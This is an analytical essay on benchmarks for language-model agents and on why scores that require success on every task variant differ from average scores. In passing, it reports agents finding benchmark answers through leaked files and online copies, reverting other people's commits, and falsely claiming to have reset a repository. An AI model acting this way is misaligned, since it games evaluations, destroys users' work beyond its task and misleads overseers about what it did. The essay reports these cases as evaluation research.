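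The same thing happens with current models on *AppWorld-UL*, which alters AppWorld tasks so that an agent can complete them only by consulting a simulated user. Its scores also require the agent to ask all the necessary questions. In one group of 34 scenarios, the request omits something essential, such as which of two notes to attach to an email. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 26 of the group's 102 tasks when it acted by writing code, but completed no scenarios. When it called the APIs one at a time through its built-in function calling, it solved only 19 tasks but completed three scenarios. Scenario scores are usually above the cube of the task score, but the zero is below it. That cube is 1.7%, or about half a scenario out of 34, so the zero is only weak evidence that successes fall in different scenarios more often than chance would predict.

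Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest agent overall in that study, solved half of the same 102 tasks and completed 8 of the 34 scenarios, or 23.5%. If each of the three tasks in a scenario had an independent 50% chance of success, the expected completion rate would be 12.5%.

Small counts also make relative improvements in the scenario score look dramatic. Yang and colleagues report that their method nearly tripled Qwen2.5-7B's scenario score compared with an earlier method, from 5.36% to 14.3%. The number of solved scenarios rose from 3 to 8, while the number of solved tasks rose from 32 to 40.

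### Similar tasks that are not equivalent

The three tasks in a scenario are not semantically equivalent. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues explain that the tasks share a template, but the details in its blanks and the starting state can differ. For example, an order for a medium red shirt can be right for one task and wrong for another. The tasks also share an evaluation program, but the values it checks for change with the task.

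The scenario score therefore mainly tests whether the agent's procedure works for whatever details the template supplies. Code that succeeded on the red shirt will fail on the blue one if the agent reruns it unchanged. In ReCode, by contrast, one correct algorithm solves every version, though some names in the code may need to change.

The three requests from one AppWorld template are phrased almost alike, so an agent could complete every scenario and still stumble on a differently worded request, such as "a medium tee, red if they have it". A set of paraphrases would test wording, but they may all have the same starting state and so never test the agent with a toaster already in the cart.

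A failure is also harder to interpret than when the variants are rewordings of one problem. If a model solves a problem in one wording but fails in an equivalent one, the difference must come from the wording or from chance. If an agent buys the red shirt but fails to find the blue one on the third page, the second task may have been harder. Each task comes with a working solution, which shows that the task is possible but not that the three are equally difficult.

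### Randomized mathematics problems

Two mathematics benchmarks apply the same rule to templates with changing numbers, and their larger samples make some of these effects easier to see. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *UGMathBench* from 5,062 undergraduate problems in their university's online homework system, which gives students different numbers to prevent cheating. Each problem has three versions, and *effective accuracy* is the share of problems that a model solves in all three.

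In *DynaMath*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested models that can read images. They wrote 501 "seed questions" as Python programs, most of which draw a new diagram or graph on every run, and generated ten variants of each. Their *worst-case accuracy* is the share of seed questions for which a model answers all ten variants correctly. Like effective accuracy, it is an all-variants score, though here the variants have different correct answers.

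The models below date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. The fourth column again shows the score a model would get if it had the same, independent chance of solving every variant. This is the average cubed for *UGMathBench* and the average to the tenth power for *DynaMath*.

| Model and benchmark | Variants | Average score | Average to the power of the number of variants | All-variants score |
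|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, *UGMathBench* | 3 | 68.0% | 31.4% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o, *UGMathBench* | 3 | 60.4% | 22.0% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o, *DynaMath* | 10 | 63.7% | 1.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *DynaMath* | 10 | 64.8% | 1.3% | 35.3% |

GPT-4o keeps 83% of its average score on *UGMathBench* and 54% on *DynaMath*. The images in *DynaMath* may contribute to the gap, but it is also stricter because it uses ten variants rather than three, so the percentages do not show which kind of problem makes the model less reliable.

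Scoring each version separately hides nearly all of the inconsistency. On *UGMathBench*, o1-mini scored 68.02%, 67.95% and 68.04% on the three versions, so its worst-condition score is almost identical to its average. Its effective accuracy, which counts only problems solved in all three versions, is nearly 12 points lower because the version it gets wrong differs from problem to problem.

Xu and colleagues call the difference between average and effective accuracy the *reasoning gap*, and divide it by effective accuracy to get *robustness efficiency*, for which lower is better. The two measures can rank the same model very differently. DeepSeek-MOE-16B-Chat has the smallest reasoning gap of all 23 models, at 3.85 points, but the worst robustness efficiency, at 196.6%, because its average accuracy is only 5.8% and the gap is most of that.

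They also say that effective accuracy measures "true reasoning", on the grounds that a model that can reason its way through a problem should solve every version of it. This claim is too strong, because someone who understands a method can still slip on one set of numbers, and calculation mistakes were the largest category when they examined o1-mini's errors. In a random sample of 100 problems that o1-mini got wrong at least once, it got 56 wrong in all three versions. This consistency helps to explain why its effective accuracy is so far above the cube.

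The gap is better supported as a hint of memorization. If one version of a problem has leaked into a model's training data, the model may answer that version from memory and fail the others. Xu and colleagues simulated such a leak by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on only one version of part of the test set. The gap grew as expected, but only slightly, from 3.43 points with 5% of the test set to 4.64 points with 20%.

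*DynaMath* has clearer examples of answers that are right for the wrong reason. One seed question shows the graph of |x − a|, a V shape with its corner at x = a, and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. The correct answer is no when a = 0 and yes for any other value. GPT-4o answered correctly for the unshifted graph, but in most of the shifted variants it still placed the corner at zero. On another question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept giving 2π as the period of a sine wave, whatever the graph showed. A benchmark that used only the standard version of each question would have credited both answers.

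Zou and colleagues checked whether chance could explain such failures. They had four models answer 501 questions five times at temperature 0, and the repeated answers matched the first 92.5% to 99.0% of the time. GPT-4o's rate was 94.1%, which still leaves room for chance over ten variants, because if each answer had that probability of staying the same, all ten would do so only 54% of the time. A more telling measure is the share of seed questions that a model could solve in some variants but failed in others with the same answer on every repetition. That share was 21.8% for GPT-4o and 29.9% for Qwen2-VL-72B, whose repeated answers matched the first 98.9% of the time.

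Zou and colleagues describe the variations as posing no challenge to humans, but they did not measure human worst-case accuracy over ten variants of each seed question. Twenty students together answered two variants of each, averaging 77.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst-case accuracy of 35.3% therefore has no human equivalent to compare it with.

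## Tool-using agents given reworded instructions

AppWorld changes the details of a task but hardly changes the wording of the request. Two other projects reword the request and keep the task the same. One counts successes over repeated runs and the other compares average accuracies, so an agent can succeed with some wordings of a task and fail with others without either measure showing it.

### ReliabilityBench and its three settings

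Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tests agents on short errands such as booking a flight or closing a support ticket. An agent that manages an errand once may still fail on a second try, with a different wording, or when a tool breaks down. Gupta puts all three into one score:

$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\text{pass}^{k}\bigl(\text{perturb}_{\varepsilon}(\tau)\bigr)\;\middle|\;\text{fault level }\lambda\right]$$

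Here τ is a task, and the average runs over all tasks. The agent attempts each task k times, and every attempt has to succeed, as in pass^k.

The setting ε is the level of rewording. At 0, the agent gets the original request. Level 0.1 adds synonyms, other date formats and a different order of conditions. Level 0.2 adds paraphrases, irrelevant information and corrections, where the user revises a detail partway through. The levels are labels rather than measured distances. In Gupta's formal definition, paraphrases and corrections start at 0.3, but the experiments include them at 0.2, the highest level tested.

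λ controls how often tools fail. At λ = 0.2, 17.5% of tool calls have faults, which include timeouts, rate-limit refusals, and incomplete or outdated data. R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in both of two runs, with every task reworded at level 0.2 and these faults switched on.

As in AppWorld, success depends only on the state in which the agent leaves the simulated system. One task asks for the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, and the database contains one flight at 500 and another at 300. The agent passes if Bob ends up with a confirmed reservation on the cheaper flight. A reworded request has to lead to the same reservation. Gupta calls this an action metamorphic relation, after a method of software testing that checks how a program's outputs should relate when its inputs change in a known way. In symbols, if S₀ is the starting state, S_f the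 final state after the original request and S′_f the final state after the reworded one, then

$$v(S_f,S_0)=v(S'_f,S_0)$$

where the checker v returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two failures would also satisfy this equation, but R gives credit only for successes.

R is stricter than an average, but it requires success on repeated runs at one level of rewording, not on every wording. Each value of R is therefore the score for one condition, and the lowest is a worst-condition score. R would be close to an all-variants score if each of the k runs used a new rewording, but the formula applies pass^k to a single reworded task.

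Gupta also summarizes an agent by its "surface volume", which integrates R over all three settings. That is a kind of average, so good results at one level can offset bad results at another.

### What 20 tasks can show

Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks, five each from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two scaffolds, ReAct and Reflexion, the second of which has the model review its failures and try to correct its approach. With three levels of rewording, two scaffolds, two fault levels and two runs per configuration, each model completed 20 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 480 episodes. Another 320 episodes tested the types of tool fault separately.

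Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at level 0.2. Each model ran 160 episodes at each level, so this is a drop from 155 episodes to 141.

| Model and scaffold | Original wording | Rewording level 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, both scaffolds | 155 of 160 (96.9%) | 141 of 160 (88.1%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ReAct | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 72 of 80 (90.0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Reflexion | 77 of 80 (96.3%) | 69 of 80 (86.3%) |
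| GPT-4o, both scaffolds | 152 of 160 (95.0%) | 142 of 160 (88.8%) |

Both headline figures are success rates for single runs, with and without tool faults, so neither is a value of R for k = 2. The abstract calls the 96.9% a pass@1 score, but the caption to a plot of R labels it pass² without faults. The caption can't be right, because the fault-free condition has only 40 pairs of runs, and no whole number of pairs out of 40 gives 96.9%.

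The failure counts still put bounds on pass². Gemini's 19 failures at level 0.2 affected between 10 and 19 of the 80 pairs, depending on how often both runs of a pair failed. With the fault levels and scaffolds again combined, pass² at that level was therefore between 76.3% and 87.5%, compared with between 93.8% and 96.3% for the original wording.

Gains could have offset at most five losses in this experiment, because Gemini failed only five episodes with the original wording. Between 14 and 19 of the 160 episodes went from success to failure, depending on how many of those five improved. If an agent had a lower starting score, far more gains and losses could cancel out.

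The fall is harder to generalize because it comes from so few tasks. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 episodes at a given level, so two tasks that the agent could no longer solve after rewording could account for all 14 additional failures. Gupta takes the fall as evidence of brittleness to paraphrasing, but level 0.2 also adds irrelevant information and corrections, and the results do not separate their effects from that of paraphrasing. Gupta's claim that simpler scaffolds are more robust has even weaker support, since ReAct and Reflexion differ by three episodes out of 80 at level 0.2.

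Run-to-run variation may also account for some of the failures. For ReAct without tool faults, Gupta reports a pass@1 of 87.5% and a pass² of 75% on travel tasks, and 91.7% and 83.3% on support tasks. Both drops from pass@1 to pass² are as large as possible, which happens only if the agent never failed the same task on both attempts. The same holds for shopping, and scheduling had no failures. However, the percentages do not fit a design with five tasks per area, so they are weak evidence.

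The tasks are also easy by current standards. In that breakdown, the agents averaged 2.1 tool calls for scheduling and no more than 5.4 for any other area. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls ReliabilityBench the closest earlier work to its own study of reliability, but criticizes it for covering only two models and only short tasks. Both models were old when Gupta's paper appeared in January 2026. The paper is dated January 2025, and Gupta measured the costs in December 2024.

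### The Princeton ratio

A much larger experiment uses a simpler measure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures of reliability, one of which is prompt robustness:

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_{0}},\,1\right)$$

Acc₀ is the agent's accuracy on the original instructions, and Acc_para is its average accuracy on paraphrases. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as written and 72% when the instructions are paraphrased scores 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. Dividing by Acc₀ is meant to separate sensitivity to wording from ability, so an agent that solves few tasks can still score 1 if paraphrasing does not lower its average.

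ReCode's Robust Drop also compares results before and after a change, but it uses the all-variants score where the Princeton ratio uses an average. The two measures can give completely different results, as in the example below, which has four tasks, each with its original instruction and two paraphrases.

| | Original | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B | Both paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
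| Task 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Task 3 | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Task 4 | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The agent passes half of the original tasks and four of the eight paraphrased ones, so the ratio of the two pass rates is 1, the best possible value. Its all-variants score is 25%, half its pass rate on the original tasks, whether or not the original counts as one of the variants. With paraphrase B, the agent no longer solves task 2 but does solve task 3, so the loss and the gain cancel out in the ratio.

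Paraphrases can also help agents in practice. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent can skip two steps of reasoning. If an agent fails the original question but answers this version correctly, that success offsets a failure caused by a paraphrase elsewhere.

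The cap prevents an agent from scoring above 1 when paraphrases help on balance, but gains and losses can still cancel out below 1. It also lowers the expected score slightly. If paraphrasing makes no difference on average, chance pushes the uncapped ratio above 1 about as often as below it, and the cap removes only the upward errors. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, an agent whose true ratio is 1 would score 0.98 on average.

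### Fifteen models and five paraphrases

The final version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Rabanser and colleagues tested them on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from Yao and colleagues' τ-bench. The GAIA questions require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and have short, checkable answers. The researchers left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

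GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of every task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences. It was instructed to keep all the original information. On τ-bench, the model that plays the customer also had instructions to keep using this style in its later messages, so the rewording affects the whole conversation.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public leaderboard for the study, lists prompt robustness between 0.76 and 0.96 for the 15 agents, with a median of 0.87. The agents handled technical changes better. On two similar ratios that compare accuracy before and after a change, the median was 1.00 for tool faults and 0.96 for new data formats and parameter names.

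More accurate agents were not reliably more robust to reworded prompts. The agent with the highest ratio, 0.96, solved 50.3% of tasks. The most accurate agent solved 80.0% and had a ratio of 0.90, the same as an agent that solved only 27.9%. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless describe modest improvements in the latest models.

Paraphrasing the instructions reduced accuracy much less on τ-bench than on GAIA, where several models dropped considerably. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow few valid sequences of tool calls, so an agent that slightly misreads a request can still choose the right one. On GAIA, a small misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

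The final version replaces the GAIA results from an earlier preprint, in which agents could find the answers. A file in a directory open to the agent contained the correct answer, the paths of attached files revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The Princeton team fixed the first two problems and blocked common sites hosting the copies. An agent that can look up an answer depends less on understanding the request, so these leaks could have distorted measurements of prompt robustness as well as accuracy.

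None of the published ratios can be converted into an all-variants score, because they don't show how failures are spread across tasks. An agent with a baseline of 80% and a ratio of 0.90 has 72% accuracy on the paraphrases. If it passes all five paraphrases of 72% of the tasks and none of the others, its all-variants score is 72%. If the same number of failures is spread so that every task has at least one failed paraphrase, the score is zero.

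Each task has five paraphrases with a pass-or-fail result, so computing the stricter score would only require counting the tasks that passed on all five. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each unchanged task five times, which provides a suitable comparison. Results often differed between those runs, even though the temperature was 0 wherever a model allowed it. If the share of tasks that passed on all five paraphrases were well below the share that passed in all five runs of the original, run-to-run variation would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

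### AgentPerturb and AgentRobustBench

Two other benchmarks from 2026 make more kinds of change to each task. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which consists of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which requires agents to use several software applications. Every task has twelve altered versions. Each version changes the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation or the tool descriptions by removing information, adding irrelevant material or introducing errors.

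All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. A high score on the unchanged tasks did not guarantee a high score on the altered ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the best original score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, but fell to 47.0, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3.

Few of these twelve versions are rewordings in the usual sense. In the three with missing information, the final answer stays the same, but the agent must first ask for the missing fact, which the original task did not require. The other nine keep the original success check, although some contain false information. An all-variants score over all twelve would therefore mix tolerance of irrelevant text with the ability to notice gaps and errors.

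The paper's averages barely narrow down the all-variants score. Claude Opus 5 solved 8 of the 25 original Toolathlon tasks and scored 28.3% on the altered versions, or about 85 successes in 300 episodes. If those successes included all twelve versions of seven tasks, the all-variants score would be 28%. The score would be zero if they were spread over eight or more tasks and no task was solved in all twelve versions.

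Some evidence suggests that the true figure would be well below the average. Xu, Han and colleagues found only moderate correlations between the task-level losses under different changes, and each kind of change affected a partly different set of tasks. They also ran each model only once per version, mostly at its default temperature, so run-to-run variation would lower the figure further.

An all-variants score requires the task-by-task results behind that comparison. The released artifacts include detailed labels for 30 failed episodes. If they also contain the outcome of every episode, the score is simple to calculate for Toolathlon, because its results are pass or fail. APEX-Agents gives partial credit and would first need a pass mark. Unscored runs, which Xu, Han and colleagues leave out of their averages, are also a problem. If a task has eleven passes and its twelfth result is missing,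 it is impossible to tell whether the agent passed all twelve.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 types of change to 199 tasks that require a tool call in response to a single request, producing 3,522 altered tasks. Four types affect only the text that the model reads, by adding typos to the request or by paraphrasing the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions. Other types add confusingly similar tools, attach misleading information about cost or speed, or make the first tool call fail.

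Across 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the four text changes lowered average accuracy by 0.9 to 4.9 percentage points. Misleading tool information lowered it by about 40 points, and failed calls by about 30. The smaller drops from text changes fit the Princeton finding that paraphrases do less harm when the task leaves the agent few choices, since making one tool call involves fewer choices than booking a flight.

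Zhou and colleagues conclude that every model is robust to the text changes. The averages cannot establish that, for the same reason a Princeton ratio of 1 cannot. LoopTool-32B, the most accurate model on the unchanged tasks at 77.9%, averaged 74.5% on the text changes. If each task comes in all four text versions, its all-variants score could be anywhere from zero to 74.5%. The 95% intervals also extend about seven points in either direction, which is more than the drops in accuracy.

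AgentRobustBench is still the easier of the two to rescore. Zhou and colleagues released the data and code, and score every answer as right or wrong by fixed rules. Anyone can therefore run an open model on the text versions, group the results by original task, and count the tasks with no failures. Including all 22 types would be less fair, because tasks from one of the five source benchmarks skip twelve of them and so would have fewer chances to fail.

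## Coding agents on rewritten repositories

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly change the instructions and tool descriptions that an agent reads. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud and colleagues keep the request the same and rewrite the code that the agent has to repair. They report average success rates, not an all-variants score, but they tested every agent on 20 variants of each task and ran it 20 times on the original. This makes the study a good case for examining how all-variants scoring would affect coding agents' results.

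### Fourteen transformations

Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature in a real repository. The study uses 14 ways of rewriting the repository's code without changing what the program does.

Nine of the transformations rewrite existing code. Four change conditions by swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and negating its test, splitting `if A and B` into two nested `if` statements, turning a comparison around, or putting `not not` in front of a condition. Two change loops by replacing a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop or unrolling one pass of a `while` loop. The other three reorder the operands of an addition or similar operation, rename a local variable, or split a string into two joined pieces.

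The remaining five insert code that has no effect. One wraps a block in a condition that is always true, one wraps it in an error handler that passes every error on, and one adds a block that never runs. For the last two, a language model picks out method names and quoted strings from the issue, and the transformation adds an unused method or string with the same text as a decoy. An agent that searches the repository for words from the issue will find the decoys along with the relevant code.

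Here is a simplified, made-up example. The original code is

```python
for price in prices:
    if price > 0 and price < limit:
        total += price
```

and a variant could be

```python
for price in prices:
    if 0 < price:
        if limit > price:
            note = "discount missing"
            total += price
```

The variant turns both comparisons around, splits the condition and adds a decoy string from the issue.

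Such changes are harder to make safely in a repository than in a single function. For example, swapping the operands of `a + b` is harmless for numbers but changes the result for strings, so the program swaps them only when it can infer suitable types for both. Mahmud and colleagues tested each transformation separately at every applicable place in three projects, and none of the roughly 43,000 tests changed its result. They did not repeat this check on each variant given to an agent.

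### How the sampler builds a variant

A sampler draws three of the 14 transformations for each variant. For each transformation, it also draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability, so a variant may have changes in a few files or throughout the repository. The sampler always includes the files that the reference repair modifies, since the agent has to find and edit those. In each included file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the transformation fits. The transformations target a median of about 7% of the lines of source code.

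The issue and test files do not change, so the same tests measure success on the original and every variant. As in ReCode, the sampler draws changes at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones, so the researchers describe their results as lower bounds.

### 54 tasks and eight agents

The study uses 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 repair tasks. A repair succeeds if it makes the issue's failing tests pass and breaks no tests that passed before. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all 54 tasks in an earlier run, so success rates on them are higher than on the benchmarks as a whole.

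The study tested four models, Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. Each model ran in two scaffolds, making eight agents. The mini-SWE agent scaffold gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has 13 tools and can hand parts of the work to subagents. Running the eight agents on two benchmarks gave 16 configurations. Each agent ran 20 times on each original task and once on each of the task's 20 variants, completing 2,160 runs, for a total of 17,280 across all eight.

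### Small drops, unevenly spread

Rewriting lowered the success rate in 13 of the 16 configurations, by 2.2 percentage points on average across all 16.

| Scaffold and benchmark | Success on originals | Average drop, four models | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent, Verified | 89.05% | 1.34 points | 2.7 (MiniMax) |
| OpenCode, Verified | 81.20% | 1.88 points | 5.5 (Qwen) |
| mini-SWE agent, Pro | 76.35% | 1.88 points | 6.7 (Opus) |
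| OpenCode, Pro | 79.33% | 3.65 points | 4.2 (Kimi) |

The drop was statistically significant in six configurations, meaning its 95% interval excluded zero. If rewriting made no difference, chance would produce on average fewer than one such interval in 16, so the effect is very likely real. However, the intervals cover only chance variation on these tasks, so they don't show how large the drop would be on the rest of either benchmark.

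"Jagged" in the title refers to the lack of a stable ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 and 0.5. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that mini-SWE agent, the simpler scaffold, is more robust. That holds for the four-model averages but not for every model, because MiniMax on Verified and Opus on Pro both lost more in mini-SWE agent. Opus accounts for nearly all of the mini-SWE agent loss on Pro, where the other three models lost about 0.3 points on average.

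Three tasks produced roughly two thirds of the 6.7-point drop for Opus, and the success rate on one of them fell by 50 points. Individual tasks are hard to judge because, with 20 runs per condition, a change must reach about 25 points to be statistically distinguishable from zero. Of the 432 combinations of task and configuration, 14 met that threshold. Chance alone could produce that many, since 5% of 432 is about 22, although the false-positive rate is lower for tasks that an agent nearly always solves. At least two of the 14 were improvements, both on a task from the plotting library seaborn, where one agent gained 55 points and another 35. A smaller study, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), found no clear loss for Claude Code and Codex on 25 rewritten Java tasks, but the variation between runs was often larger than the effect being measured.

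Some failed runs suggest how rewriting a repository lowers agents' performance. In one, Opus searched for a keyword from the issue and was misled by decoy strings. In another, a test failed and Kimi wrongly attributed the failure to a split string it had not written, then submitted its faulty fix without investigating further.

Successful runs also cost more on the rewritten variants. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE agent. The number of steps usually rose less than the cost because agents tended to process more text at each step. Neither an average success rate nor an all-variants score measures this extra work.

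### Why the study reports averages

All four models ran at temperature 1.0, so run-to-run variation could explain any single failure on a variant. Mahmud and colleagues therefore estimate two probabilities for each task, one from the 20 runs on the original and one from the 20 runs on variants, and subtract the second from the first.

They could have spent the 20 variant runs differently, for instance on five variants with four runs each. Both plans give the right average in the long run, but one is more precise. Let p_V be the agent's chance of success on variant V, and let μ be the average of p_V over all the variants that the sampler could draw. Chance enters the estimate of μ in two ways. Some variants are harder than others, and σ² is the variance of p_V between variants. The agent can also succeed or fail by luck on a fixed variant, and ν is the average of that variance, p_V(1 − p_V).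 With N variants, K runs on each, and R = NK runs in total,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu})=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{\nu}{NK}=\frac{K\sigma^2+\nu}{R}$$

An agent's results vary randomly between runs, and the error from this variation depends only on the total number of runs, R. The error from differences in difficulty shrinks only with more variants, because rerunning the agent on the same variant doesn't correct for that variant being unusually easy or hard. For a fixed R, the total error is therefore smallest when each variant is run once (K = 1).

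Suppose an agent always solves half of the possible variants and has a 0.6 chance of solving each of the others. Then μ is 0.8, σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.12. The standard error of the estimate is 8.9 percentage points with 20 variants run once each, 11.8 points with five variants run four times each, and 21.4 points with one variant run 20 times.

The efficient plan runs each variant only once, so it cannot separate the two kinds of chance. If an agent passes 16 of 20 variants, it may have an 80% chance of passing each one, or it may always pass those 16 and always fail the other four. The paper's appendix describes σ² as a measure of consistency, but the experiment cannot estimate it without a second run on the same variants. For the same budget, adding that run would make the average less precise.

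### What an all-20 rule would do

An all-20 score can be far below the average score even when rewriting the code has no effect on the agent's performance. For example, an agent that solves each task 95% of the time would average 95% but pass all 20 attempts on only about 36% of tasks (0.95²⁰).

Scoring the 20 runs on the original by the same rule would show this, because that score would also be about 36%. The comparison still distorts the size of any real loss, as three invented tasks illustrate.

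| Success rate on original | Success rate on variants | Chance of passing all 20 originals | Chance of passing all 20 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 100% | 36% |
| 95% | 90% | 36% | 12% |
| 80% | 30% | 1% | 0% |

When a task counts as solved only if all 20 runs pass, a five-point drop in pass rate on a task the agent had always passed becomes a 64-point drop. A 50-point drop on a task it passed less reliably barely changes the score, because the agent would rarely have passed all 20 runs on the original.

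The last column depends on the average chance of success, μ, but not on σ². The sampler draws the variants independently and the agent attempts each one once, so the probability of passing all 20 is μ²⁰. An agent with a 95% chance on every variant has the same 36% chance of passing all 20 as one that always solves 95% of the possible variants and never solves the rest. In this design, the all-20 rule is no better than the average at distinguishing sensitivity to rewriting from ordinary unreliability.

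Raising a benchmark's average score to the twentieth power would underestimate its all-variants score because some tasks are harder than others. AppWorld's scenario scores are higher than the cube of its average task scores for the same reason. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2 on unmodified repositories in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent, it solved 63.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 49.1% on all five attempts, far more than the 10% expected if every task were equally hard.

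*A Jagged Frontier* plots only the difference between the two success rates for each task, which is not enough to compute the all-20 score for either the originals or the variants. A difference of zero could mean 20 successes out of 20 on both, or 12 on both. An agent that did worse on the variants than on the original must have failed at least one variant, so the number of these losses sets an upper limit on the all-20 score for variants. There were losses in 65 of 224 combinations of task and agent on SWE-bench Verified and in 79 of 208 on Pro. Pooled over the eight agents, the all-20 score on variants is therefore at most 71% on Verified and 62% on Pro, compared with average scores of about 84% and 75%, and it could be far lower. Counting gains in the same way gives upper limits of 84% and 79% for the originals, but these are so close to the average scores that they add almost no information.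 The differences between the two pairs of limits therefore do not estimate the harm from rewriting.

A strict rule would also change which transformations matter, because an agent would have to handle nearly every one that fits the repository to pass all 20 of a task's variants. Each transformation should appear in about four of the 20, and the chance that a particular one is never drawn is below 1%. Passing would take some luck too, because each agent faced its own random variants, with decoy words chosen by its own model.

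Flaws in the original task would also lower an all-20 score, even if nobody had rewritten the code. In one issue from the forum software NodeBB, the requested change breaks a unit test, but the instructions forbid changing any tests. Three agents went back and forth between these demands, and whether a run passed depended partly on how the agent resolved the conflict.

### Agents that undo the changes

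Some agents noticed that the code looked strange. MiniMax, working on the web browser qutebrowser, checked the commit history and found that the latest commit had introduced the odd passages. It restored the earlier version before making its final changes. Qwen also reset a repository, but only after falsely claiming several times that it had done so. When a variant contained many decoys, agents reverted the changes so often that Mahmud and colleagues limited each decoy to ten files.

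The tests cannot detect that an agent has restored the original code, because the original and rewritten code behave alike. If the agent successfully repairs the restored code, the run counts as a pass on the variant. Such a pass is evidence that the agent can recognize and remove suspicious edits, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could have worked with them. If many runs passed this way, the average drop understates the effect of rewriting. It is unclear how many did, because the researchers analyzed only 20 runs by hand and chose them largely for unusual results or likely interference from the transformations.

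In a real project, the latest commit usually contains somebody's work, so an agent that reverts it because it looks odd does damage that these tests would miss, although someone who only wants the issue fixed might accept the pass. Counting reverted runs separately or giving agents a repository without the earlier history would make the score easier to interpret.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents agents from undoing at least one kind of change, the renaming of files, modules, classes and functions. A translator between the agent and the repository shows the agent only the new names, in both the code and the issue, and converts its commands back before they run. Resetting the repository would therefore not reveal the old names. The study also rewords the issue, reorders definitions within files, and rewrites the code near the bug.

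All four changes together lowered success on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Renaming had the largest effect, lowering success by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models with separate results for each change, while no other change lowered it by more than 3.4 points on its own. This may help explain the smaller drops in *A Jagged Frontier*, whose sampler renames only local variables and so leaves intact most of the names that an issue mentions. On one task from the web framework Django, an agent produced the same repair with and without the changes, but it took 217 actions with them and 37 without, against a limit of 250.

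Chen, Yang and colleagues ran each task in three rewritten versions but reported only the average, so the all-variants score is again unknown. They attribute the drops largely to memory. In a separate test, for more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, each model recalled details it had not been given. On 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini, that model solved 17.27% with or without the changes. They conclude from this that rewriting removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder. The evidence that the tasks are no harder is weak, because the model solved only 19 of the newer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified it lost about a quarter of its successes, and the same proportional loss here would be fewer than five tasks, which run-to-run variation could easily hide.

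## How the score changes with the number of variants

*UGMathBench* has three variants of each problem, *DynaMath* has ten, and ReCode's docstring category has as many as 38. Adding a variant to a task can never raise its all-variants score, so a system that scores 50% over three variants is very different from one that scores 50% over 38. How quickly the score falls depends mainly on how a system's failures are spread across tasks.

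### One task with randomly drawn variants

As before, p_V is the system's chance of success on variant V of a task, and μ is the average of p_V over all the variants that the task makers' procedure could produce, such as every reasonable wording of a request.

If someone draws one variant at random and runs the system on it once, the chance of a pass is μ. A second variant, drawn independently of the first, also has a chance μ of a pass, so both pass with probability μ². For s variants,

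$$\Pr(\text{all } s \text{ pass})=\prod_{j=1}^{s}\mathbb{E}\left[p_{V_j}\right]=\mu^{s}$$

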